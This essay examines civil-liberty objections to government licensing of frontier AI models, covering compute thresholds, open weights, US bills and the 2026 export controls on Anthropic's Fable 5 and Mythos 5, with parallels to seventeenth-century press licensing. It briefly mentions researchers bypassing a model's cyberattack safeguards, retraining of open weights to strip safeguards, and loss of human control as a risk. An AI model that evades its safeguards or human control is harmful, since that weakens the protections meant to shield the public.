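# Civil-Liberty Objections to Licensing Powerful AI Systems

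## What does it mean to license or whitelist an AI system?

A license is official permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. Governments license airlines, banks, power stations and drug makers. Since 2023, some researchers, AI companies and members of Congress have proposed that the United States also license the most powerful AI systems. A company would then need government approval before training a model, releasing it, or letting certain people use it. No US statute written for AI yet requires this, although several bills now in Congress would. Some opponents worry mainly about cost and about losing ground to China. Others think licensing would violate civil liberties, and they draw on centuries-old arguments about printing presses and censors.

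Licensing proposals usually target *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A developer makes one by running a learning procedure over a huge body of text and other data, using thousands of specialized chips. This produces the *model weights*, a very long list of numbers that determine how the model behaves. Regulators can measure the computation involved in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and many proposals use that count to decide which models to cover. Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed blueprint for AI licensing, sets the line at 10²⁶ operations, which no model had reached when the blueprint appeared. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, suggests a lower line of 10²⁵ in its Advanced AI Framework, but would cover only developers that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than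 $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

### From notification to whitelist

Take an imaginary American company, Larkspur, which earns $600 million a year from AI and plans to train a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Either threshold would catch it. The law could then put any of these gates in its way, from the mildest to the strictest:

| Gate | What Larkspur must do | If the government never replies |
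|---|---|---|
| Notification | Tell the government what it is training or releasing, and report serious accidents | Larkspur carries on |
| Registration | Enter itself and its model in an official register before starting, and keep the entry current | Larkspur carries on once it has filed |
| Certification | Have a qualified evaluator test the model and vouch for it | Larkspur carries on, though a bad report may bring a fine or bad press |
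| Power to block | Release when ready, and stop if a regulator orders it to | Larkspur carries on |
| License | Apply, supply evidence of safety, and wait for a yes | Larkspur may not proceed |
| Whitelist | Get its model, itself or its customers onto an approved list | Larkspur may not proceed, and neither may anyone else who is off the list |

The most important differences are in the right-hand column. In every row down to the power to block, an idle or understaffed agency doesn't delay Larkspur's release, because officials have to act to stop it. A license shifts the burden to Larkspur, which has to make its case and wait for approval, so an official can stop the product by not acting on the application.

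A scheme's name is a poor guide to whether it is a license. The Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) "type certification" is a license in the sense used here, since an aircraft maker cannot sell a new design without it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), however, uses "certification" for a voluntary scheme that helps an industry settle on good practice. Salvador calls licensing *approval regulation*, under which a developer must show a regulator that a model is safe before training or releasing it.

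It is also unclear how far a license differs from a power to block. Salvador argues that any regulator able to force a recall already controls the decision to release, and so is "an approval regulator in all but name." That seems slightly overstated, because a company facing a recall power can still release a system over an official's doubts and make the government justify itself afterward, which a company without a license cannot do. But a cautious company with investors to consider may well seek approval first, and then the recall power works much like a license.

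A whitelist forbids everything by default, so even a student who adapts a small model on a home computer needs an approved entry. A license with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would not affect that student. A whitelist can name models, developers or users. Lists of users are the most familiar kind, and companies sometimes draw them up themselves. Under *trusted access*, for example, a developer offers a model, or its less restricted version, only to people it has vetted.

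### Where in a model's life the gate stands

A government can also choose what to control: the chips, the training run, the release of the weights, paid online access, or the individual user.

Chips come first, and some chip sales already require a license. Export controls, which require a license to send certain goods or technology abroad, have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to US adversaries since 2022. If Larkspur wanted to build a data center in a country the rules cover, its supplier would need a license to ship the chips there. Inside the United States, Larkspur can buy as many chips as it can afford without a license. Salvador would add a domestic check by letting developers train large models only in data centers that a regulator had certified as secure. The regulator might grade each data center by the kind of attacker it could keep out.

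Licensing at the training stage would require much more of Larkspur. Under Salvador's scheme, it would file a Training Authorization Application with a new federal agency, and a board of officials and independent experts would review it. The application would describe the model's design and data, a timetable with the number of operations for each stage, the safety measures in place, and the security of the site. Larkspur would also have to predict the model's scores on standard tests at several points during training. Predicting too low would risk a forced pause, while predicting too high would mean paying for unnecessary precautions. This last requirement looks like the weakest part of the plan. Salvador concedes that the forecasting methods may miss abilities that appear suddenly, which are the ones a regulator would most want to know about.

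Most proposals require approval later, at release. Anderljung and colleagues point out that the moment of release is hard to define, because developers use new models internally and try them on paid testers well before the public sees them. A rule that covers only public release would let Larkspur run a dangerous model in its own offices.

Licensing could also extend to users. Anderljung and colleagues cite the Federal Select Agent Program as a precedent for controlling AI development. The program requires most people who possess, use or transfer certain dangerous germs and toxins to register with the government, undergo security assessments and accept inspections. If the same approach were applied to AI customers, Larkspur would have to turn away anyone without the required authorization.

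### Open and closed models

How much a gate at release can achieve depends on the form of the release. In a draft statute, the policy writer Dean W. Ball distinguishes four: putting the weights up for download; putting up the weights together with the code and training data on open-source terms; running the model on the developer's own servers and selling access to it; and shipping it inside a device. (An open-source "license" is a grant of rights by a copyright owner and has nothing to do with government permission.)

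If Larkspur keeps the weights on its own servers, the model is closed. Customers send questions and get answers back, and Larkspur can keep records, refuse requests, shut down accounts, fix flaws quickly or switch the model off. If Larkspur publishes the weights, the model becomes an *open-weight model*, which anyone can download, run and modify, and Larkspur gives up all of those controls. It cannot see what people do with their copies, and a user with some skill can retrain the model to ignore its safeguards.

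It also cannot take the model back. The weights are a computer file, and Salvador observes that having the file is functionally equivalent to having trained the model, without spending hundreds of millions of dollars. A court could order Larkspur and large websites to remove their download pages, but the order would not reach copies on private drives or on servers abroad. The standard example is LLaMA, a language model that Meta announced in February 2023. Meta gave the weights only to researchers who applied, but Anderljung and colleagues recount that users had posted them on several websites within a week.

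Closed models can also spread through theft or imitation. A thief who copies the model's file has the whole model, and Salvador cites work by the research organization RAND suggesting that even heavy spending on security may not stop a determined state. Imitation is slower and less exact. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford spent less than $600 tuning LaMA on the outputs of an OpenAI model to try to recreate ChatGPT. They later took their version offline because of cost and safety concerns, but the instructions for rebuilding it stayed on the web. Anderljung and colleagues report that later research found the method does not match the larger model's abilities.

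Advocates of licensing do not generally regard openness as bad. Anderljung and colleagues call it potentially "an important public good," since it lowers prices and lets academics study models they could never afford to train. They would hold back only the most capable models, much as security researchers keep a software flaw quiet until the maker has a patch. Openness still creates a legal difficulty, because a power to block can work on a closed model after release but on an open model only before release.

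### The proposals, 2023 to 2026

In April 2023 Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the country needed a licensing regime for AI. The idea became widely known on May 16, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license and audit AI models. It was unusual for the head of a leading company to ask for a permit system for its own products, and critics have been suspicious of the motive ever since.

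*Frontier AI Regulation* followed in July. Its 24 contributors included people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though the paper warns that a listed name does not mean agreement with every claim. It presents licensing as the strictest option, above voluntary standards and fines from a supervisory authority. Licensing would start with the release of models and might extend to their development. The paper is more cautious than its reputation suggests. It describes licensing as "only warranted for the highest-risk AI activities" and says it might have been excessive for the models of 2023. It also warns that regulation can increase the power of companies already in the market.

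Others proposed broader requirements. In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework that would make a license depend on risk management, pre-release testing, data governance and incident reporting. *AI Licensing for a Better Future* was an open letter published that autumn by Encode Justice, a youth movement, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk. It backed a tiered system in which a developer would have to demonstrate that an advanced model was "ethical, fair, safe, and reliable" and that its benefits outweighed its risks. That test is far wider than whether a model helps people build weapons. An official applying it would have to judge bias and "behavioral manipulation," which means judging what a model says.

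President Biden's executive order of late 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but not to get permission for them. Salvador's blueprint, published in August 2024, was partly an attempt to show that licensing could work in practice. It has five phases, from first ideas to monitoring after release, with a government checkpoint at the end of each.

Political support for licensing was weakening by May 2025, when Altman returned to the Senate and asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down." Fortune (2025) described the testimony as far different from his appearance two years earlier. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the think tank CSIS, reports that the strictest state bills failed while modest ones close to existing industry practice became law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws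 passed in California, New York and Illinois. These laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, so they fall under notification on the ladder above, with some additional documentation requirements.

Stronger proposals returned in June 2026 with Dario Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Amodei explained that Anthropic, which Amodei runs, had backed transparency laws because detailed rules written too early might have missed the real dangers. The situation changed with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that, by Anthropic's account, had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Amodei now wants government to treat frontier models roughly as the FAA treats airplanes. Outside experts would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control,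 and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release only on those grounds, with protections against political favoritism. Amodei adds that stricter measures may be necessary if models come to resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft.

Despite the airplane comparison, the framework Anthropic published alongside the essay mostly stops short of requiring a license. Larkspur would not have to wait for approval before a release. An agency would review its test results and could seek fines or a ban on further releases if the testing was inadequate or found a significant risk of catastrophe. In one version, the agency would have to ask a court to impose these penalties. OpenAI had published its own plan eight days earlier, and the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) regards the two as sharply different because OpenAI's evaluator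 could not block a release.

Congress has since produced something for nearly every rung:

- In July, members of the House introduced a "kill switch" bill after a hacking incident involving an OpenAI model. As Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, described it, the government could shut down or restrict risky models, which is a power to block.
- The FRONTIER Act, also from July, would license the auditors and leave the models unlicensed, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it.
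- In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that combined a power to block unsafe models with a duty of care for AI companies and would override state AI laws, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported.
- The Ban Superintelligence Act would require a permit to work on "advanced" AI at all. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, notes that a new cabinet secretary would decide what counts as advanced and would have complete access to developers' data centers, with prison terms of up to 20 years for the worst offenders.
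- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is a license in the plain sense, with approval necessary before any advanced model's release. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, remark that it would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does, a practice that critics call *de facto licensing*: a nominally voluntary process that companies cannot in practice refuse.
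- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with sponsors from both parties, would place government evaluators inside the companies. They would test models before internal use as well as before release, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

### Why advocates want permission in advance

The law ordinarily deals with dangerous conduct by forbidding the harm and punishing whoever causes it. Advocates of licensing think this fails for a small class of AI models. They argue that some future model (or a present one) could help a person with little training to make a biological weapon or disable critical infrastructure. Nobody can be sure which model until someone tests it, because abilities can appear that the developer neither planned nor noticed. Users keep finding ways around safeguards against misuse. Once a model's weights are out, the ability spreads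 to criminals and hostile governments that no regulator can reach. A court could impose a penalty only after the harm had happened, and no penalty would undo it. Anthropic picks its four categories of risk partly because the potential harm in each is "severe, difficult to reverse."

Salvador illustrates the point with an American drug disaster. In 1937 a company sold a liquid medicine for strep throat after testing only its flavor, appearance and fragrance. The medicine contained a poison used as antifreeze. Federal inspectors recovered the remaining 234 gallons, but more than 100 people had died, and in 1938 Congress began to require evidence of safety before sale. Inspectors could not recover an AI model's file in this way once thousands of people had copied it.

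Salvador also argues that developers collect most of the reward from a successful model while the whole population bears the risk of a catastrophe, so even a careful company under competitive pressure will tend to take more risk than the public would choose.

Whether the danger is this great is the most disputed step in the argument for licensing, and the rest of the argument depends on it. Even if one accepts it, the argument is weaker for closed models than for open weights. Larkspur could switch off access to a closed model within minutes of an order, so a power to block releases would seem to achieve much of what a license would. Advocates answer that a single user might get what they need before the switch-off, and that a thief might take the weights before release, which is why some of them want to require a license before training.

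Critics of licensing raise four civil-liberty objections. People use AI models to write, learn and argue, so a rule against releasing one without permission looks like a *prior restraint*, a government order or permit rule that blocks expression before it occurs. An official who can refuse to license a model can use that power to punish companies and viewpoints they dislike. If only approved developers may build the strongest models and only approved customers may use them, everyone else loses an equal chance to benefit from them. To catch people who train or run models without a license, the government may have to monitor who buys chips, what runs in data centers, and perhaps what people do on their own computers.

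## What happened when the United States restricted AI models in 2026?

The Trump administration began 2026 opposed to AI licensing. By July it was deciding, model by model, when the public could use the newest systems from two companies. Congress passed no law during that time. The Commerce Department used an existing power over exports against Anthropic, and OpenAI then held back a model because officials asked it to. Critics of licensing now cite these events as evidence that officials who can grant permission will use that power arbitrarily.

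### From an "FDA for AI" to a voluntary order

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, it offered the model only to selected companies and agencies, under a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their own software first. The model's hacking ability alarmed the White House. On May 6, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said officials were studying an order to hold back new models until they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug," according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). Such an order would be a form of approval regulation, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies to medicines.

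The White House soon retreated. Görgen (2026) recounts in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* that chief of staff Susie Wiles reportedly played down Hassett's remark, and that a leaked draft of the order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. The draft still gave the government access to the most capable models for 90 days before launch. President Trump called off the signing on May 21, after Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and former White House AI adviser David Sacks each spoke to him. Trump said the order "could have been a blocker" to America's lead over China. Sacks reportedly worried that voluntary reviews might become mandatory.

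On June 2 Trump signed a milder version, Executive Order 14409. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models," models whose hacking ability passes a threshold that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets using classified tests. A developer could give the government up to 30 days with such a model before sharing it with anyone else, and could work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who would get it early. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order did not define its key term, "covered frontier model."

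Under one clause of the order, nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) reported that Sacks cited the clause as proof that the order did not create an FDA for AI. But the clause only prevents officials from relying on that section to create a license. The order preserves every power that agencies already have by law, including the Commerce Department's power to require export licenses, and it does not let private parties enforce its terms in court.

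### The letter of June 12

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. It gave the public Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon then reported a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

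Anthropic received the government's letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a license before providing either model to any foreign country or to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick cited export laws and threatened criminal and civil penalties, but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so that night it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

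The June 12 measure was an "is informed" letter to Anthropic. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes this kind of letter as a confidential notice to one company that it now needs a license for a particular export. Some accounts, including one from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, mistakenly call the measure an executive order. The executive order of June 2 is a separate document and imposes no duty on Anthropic.

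The distinction matters because a letter of this kind needs little process. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review applications for export licenses, but Kessler said they don't have to sign off on a letter that imposes the license requirement (S&P Global, 2026).

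Sources also differ on whether the government had put AI models under export control before. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model, while Tech Policy Press refers to an existing control category for model weights. Both are right, because sending someone the weights is different from letting them use the model. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that put certain model weights under export control. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and never enforced it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the rule covered only weights. Commerce had never before treated a model itself as the controlled item, or a foreigner's use of one as an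 export.

Commerce had long said the opposite about remote access. The law firm Mayer Brown cites three of the department's advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which concluded that using software over the internet is not an export if the software itself stays where it is. A bill now in Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think the department lacks that power. The letter was also much broader than the regulation it cited, which concerns military-intelligence users in listed countries such as China and Russia. The letter applied equally to civilians from countries such as Canada.

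Commerce's best answer may be *distillation*, in which a rival trains its own model on a stronger model's replies. If enough replies can reproduce some of the technology, giving access might amount to giving the technology away. *Harvard Law Review* doubts this, because export rules already let companies share finished software with foreign nationals in the United States, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct the original code from it. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later.

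### How the models came back

Objections to the letter came quickly. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Duncan (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* that House members from both parties wanted to know whether Anthropic's rivals should expect the same treatment.

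On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a license to organizations named in an annex and to its own foreign employees. This was a whitelist of users, in the terms used earlier. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time." The letter did not restore access to Fable 5, which stayed offline even though it was the version with more safeguards.

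Lutnick withdrew all the controls on June 30, and the public could use Fable again the next day. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had meanwhile trained a new filter to block the reported technique, though this meant refusing harmless requests more often. It had also promised government testers earlier access to future models, staff to work beside them, computing power for their research, and advance copies of its reports on hackers. No statute required these promises. Lutnick said the talks had ensured Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Bove (2026).

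On the day of the second letter, OpenAI also limited a release at the government's request. It had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, its new family of models, but *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced that only a small group of partners would get the models at first, and that OpenAI had told the government who they were. The White House approved all of these organizations, which numbered about 20. According to the law firm Steptoe, the list was not public and nobody could apply to join it. OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default." The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8.

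The restrictions amounted to licensing for Anthropic from June 12 to June 30, because the company needed the government's approval and had to treat silence as a refusal. OpenAI's case is less clear, since it had received no letter and no order prevented it from releasing GPT-5.6 to everyone. Those who call the arrangement de facto licensing argue that OpenAI had just watched the government shut down a competitor's product. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes this case at length, and Kessler's testimony supports it. When Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next company to come forward, Kessler replied that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the path in the June order. That answer makes it hard to call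 the process voluntary. Still, we can only guess what would happen to a company that refused, and a court might stop Commerce from using the same tool again.

### The framework nobody outside can read

The administration said it had finished the voluntary framework by August 1, the deadline in the June order, but did not publish it. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, says officials had described it only in general terms, without naming the participating companies or the legal basis. Allen works for Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that requested documents about the framework on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act and sued for them on September 1. The two sides later agreed to narrow the request to the framework, the terms on which AI companies join a government clearinghouse for software flaws, the identity of the trusted partners,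 and the legal authority for the arrangement.

The government answered on October 30 that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none of them. The accompanying index, described in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), lists a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models," dated July 31. Officials withheld that document under three exemptions, which protect classified material, material that another law keeps secret, and privileged communications within the government. A startup therefore cannot consult it to find out whether its next model will be covered. Companies that take part have presumably seen some version of the rules, though Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) lists even that among the things outsiders do not know.

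On September 29, companies signed a more public arrangement with President Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?*, November 2026.) The commitments are voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. These requirements are closer to certification than to a license. But the Accord does not replace the unpublished framework, and Commerce still has its export powers.

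### The objection to arbitrary power

An official has arbitrary power when no settled rule limits a decision and nobody can make the official justify it. The complaint about June came from groups that seldom agree, including libertarians at the Cato Institute, progressives at the Center for American Progress, and EFF. Most do not deny that a model could be dangerous enough for the government to step in.

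One essay from the Cato Institute tests the episode against four parts of the rule of law: people should know the rules that bind them, they should know them early enough to comply, officials should act only where the law clearly lets them, and officials should treat like cases alike. The June letter did badly on all four. Anthropic, not the government, told the public about the letter, and few people had expected export law to reach a chatbot. The legal authority was doubtful, for the reasons already given. No other developer received a letter, although Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in the result, later found that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same software flaws that Fable had found in Amazon's report.

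The government can partly answer the objection about notice. Sources told Fox Business that officials had made clear to Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the June order. But the order described a voluntary review and set no standard for the safeguards a public model must have, so it was hard to know what passing would require.

Dean Ball, who advised the Trump administration on AI before becoming one of its critics on this subject, thinks there was no standard to disclose. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he writes that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get approval. That may be too strong, since the framework was finished five weeks later and could contain a standard. But as long as the framework is secret, developers outside the process still can't find out what approval requires.

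Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, concludes that the June process is worse than an FDA for AI, which Cato also opposes. A licensing agency created by Congress would have to tie its decisions to specific risks, publish its reasons, and let companies appeal. The June process did none of this, and Londoño calls it "a licensing system in disguise." Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, two longtime opponents of AI licensing, reached much the same view within days of the letter, in Out of Control's *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* They argue that every AI model has flaws that someone will eventually find, so a government that can pull a model over an unexplained flaw can pull any model at any time. They expect developers to respond by delaying releases.

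Chilson and Thierer also suspect that Anthropic may gain from the affair. It had called for a government power to block dangerous models only days earlier, and it could offer formal licensing as the sensible replacement once the improvised controls became untenable. In its June 12 statement, Anthropic said that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." Both the company and these critics want Congress to act, but Anthropic wants a law that creates a power to block releases, while Chilson and Thierer want one that keeps officials from improvising.

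There was some recourse, although Londoño says there was none. Lutnick's letter explained how to apply for a license, and Legion LegalTech's suit brought the letter before a court. But both routes are slow for a company whose main product is offline, and Anthropic got its models back through private talks instead. A company in that position has strong reasons to accept terms that no law imposes, and its rivals and customers may never learn what those terms were.

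The Center for American Progress imagines how a president could abuse such a system. Before an election, the White House could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner but not the Democratic National Committee. It could hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested, or demand changes to a model's political answers as a condition of release. The Center does not allege that any of this has happened, and it grants that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. It worries that outsiders would have little chance of noticing abuse when the rules and the list of partners are unpublished.

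### Was it retaliation?

EFF goes further and suggests, because of an earlier dispute, that the June letter may have been a punishment. In February Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon refused to accept any restrictions. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon also designated the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with federal contractors as well. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that no American company had received the label before.

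In March a federal judge, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked these measures. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* quotes her reasoning that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about its chain of command. Because the Pentagon had gone much further, Lin said the measures looked designed to punish, and she called this "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation."

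The Pentagon had made two designations under two different laws, and later rulings on them split. In August a federal court in California held that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

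These rulings can be partly reconciled, because an official can have both a real security concern and a grudge. Neither ruling is about the June letter, which a different department sent under a different law. The August ruling makes a retaliatory motive for the letter more believable, because the court found that another part of the same administration had punished the same company for its speech a few months before the letter. The September ruling suggests that a company may still lose if the government can describe a plausible risk. Chambers, a legal publisher, cautions that even the March ruling might not survive appeal or apply to different facts.

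The evidence from June is also mixed on whether the controls were retaliation for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The concern began with Amazon, and the controls lasted 18 days, whereas the Pentagon dispute has run since February. OpenAI, which had no such dispute, also had to limit its release. But OpenAI received a request, while Anthropic received an order backed by criminal penalties. Timing may explain some of that difference, because Fable was already public and GPT-5.6 was not. Stronger evidence of retaliation is that a senior official, speaking to Fox Business, blamed the controls partly on a "lack of trust" that Anthropic's attitude had created. A license requirement that depends on how cooperative a company seems could easily become a way to punish it for its opinions.

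On this evidence, retaliation is possible but unproven. According to Steptoe, Ball was also unsure whether the letter was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery." If Lutnick had given reasons, outsiders could have checked them against the treatment of other companies.

### The government's case for speed

Commerce said it was concerned that foreign military intelligence services might get hold of the models' abilities. Mayer Brown questions the legal theory but accepts that this fear has a basis in the public record, given what the models can reportedly do. Referring to reports that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House, Kessler told Congress that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government had made its own assessment of the risk.

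Officials also say Anthropic could have avoided the controls. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, they say the company brushed off their concerns on the day of the letter. A source close to Anthropic disputes this, saying that the first call included no details, only a request to take Fable down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix a problem.

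If the officials were right about the danger, anyone in the world could have used the weakness while the government drafted a rule and took comments, and a public explanation might have shown attackers where to look. A letter to one company avoids both problems. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, though none has been nearly this broad. The article adds that unless the government considers wider safety rules for AI, one-off private orders may be the only tool Commerce has.

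William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, sympathizes with officials in this position. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* sets out his view that a hostile military gets the technology if officials control too little, but if they control too much, American companies lose the sales that fund their next products and foreign buyers turn to other suppliers. The June letter also harmed security by cutting off people who were using the models to find and repair flaws in their own systems.

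The need for speed is a good defense of the first few days, since Anthropic could switch its closed models back on if the order proved mistaken. It is a weaker defense of banning every foreign national in the world, because the stated worry was about a few hostile governments. It also does not explain the secrecy that followed. By July 1 Anthropic had blocked the reported technique, and Lutnick could have said what standard Fable had failed and then met without describing the technique. Some of the framework may need to stay classified, because the June order relies on classified tests. But Protect Democracy also asked for the legal authority behind it, and disclosing that seems unlikely to help a hacker.

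## What have governments done with the power to license printing, radio and chatbots?

The American restrictions of 2026 lasted only weeks, so they can't show how officials behave after holding a licensing power for decades. Opponents of AI licensing therefore look to older permit systems, most often the licensing of books in seventeenth-century England. American radio and Chinese chatbots are more recent examples, and China's government already approves AI services one by one. The same questions apply to each system: who needed permission, what officials checked, who gained, and how the system ended or changed.

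### English printing, 1643 to 1695

The English Crown controlled the press through bishops, who approved books, and the Star Chamber, a royal court that punished offenders, until Parliament abolished the court in 1641. The Presbyterians, a rising party in Parliament, had complained loudly about press restrictions while the bishops were in charge. Liberty Fund's *Milton and Freedom of Speech* recounts that they grew impatient to impose their own controls once the bishops had fallen and the Independents, another Protestant party, had become their rivals.

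*An Ordinance for the Regulating of Printing*, which Parliament passed on June 14, 1643, forbade anyone to print or sell a book, pamphlet or paper that Parliament's licensers had not approved. The printer also had to enter the work in the register of the Stationers' Company, the London guild of printers and booksellers. Guild officers could search wherever they thought fit for unlicensed presses, wreck them, arrest authors and printers, and break open doors if anyone resisted.

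The guild gained at least as much from this as Parliament did. Its register recorded which member owned which title, and the ordinance forbade anyone to reprint a registered book without the owner's consent, so a single search could turn up both seditious books and pirated ones. Enforcement seems to have been difficult. Parliament admitted in the preamble that its earlier orders had "taken little or no effect," because people had set up private presses "in corners" faster than anyone could find them. Some printers had pirated the books of the guild's agents in revenge for being informed on.

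The poet John Milton attacked the ordinance in *Areopagitica*, a pamphlet he published without a license in November 1644. He had a personal interest, since the Stationers had recently complained to Parliament about his unlicensed writings in favor of divorce. He traces licensing to the Inquisition, but concedes that bad people might still invent something good. His better arguments concern how licensing works in practice. The state can choose a bad licenser as easily as a licenser can misjudge a book. Even an unusually wise licenser is commissioned to approve "nothing but what is vulgarly received already," so new ideas fare worst. Licensing books is also futile, he says, unless officials control every other source of bad ideas, including songs and dances, and it would take more than "twenty licensers" to examine the lutes, violins and guitars in every house.

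Much of this applies to AI. The public will blame an official who approves a dangerous model but may never learn about a useful one that was held up, so the official has a reason to refuse or delay. Milton's point about futility applies too, because holding back one model achieves little if people can get the same help from another. Anthropic made a similar argument in June when it found that weaker models could identify the same software flaws as Fable.

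Milton's most famous argument applies less well to AI. He wanted officials to let truth and falsehood "grapple," confident that truth would win. That may be a good reason to tolerate false opinions, but a working recipe for a biological weapon is dangerous because it is true, and nobody can refute it. Milton also accepted that books could do harm. He thought the authorities should watch them closely and "do sharpest justice on them as malefactors" after publication, and he would not have tolerated open Catholicism. By 1651 he was licensing a government newspaper.

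*Areopagitica* did not change the law. After the monarchy returned, Parliament set up a more elaborate system through *An Act for preventing the frequent Abuses in printing*, usually called the Licensing Act of 1662. The Lord Chancellor and senior judges licensed law books, and the secretaries of state licensed books on history and politics. The Archbishop of Canterbury and the Bishop of London licensed books on most other subjects, including medicine and philosophy, except that the universities licensed those printed there. A licenser had to certify that a book contained nothing contrary to the Christian faith, the Church of England, the government, or "good life or good manners." The licenser kept a copy so that the printer could not secretly change the text after approval.

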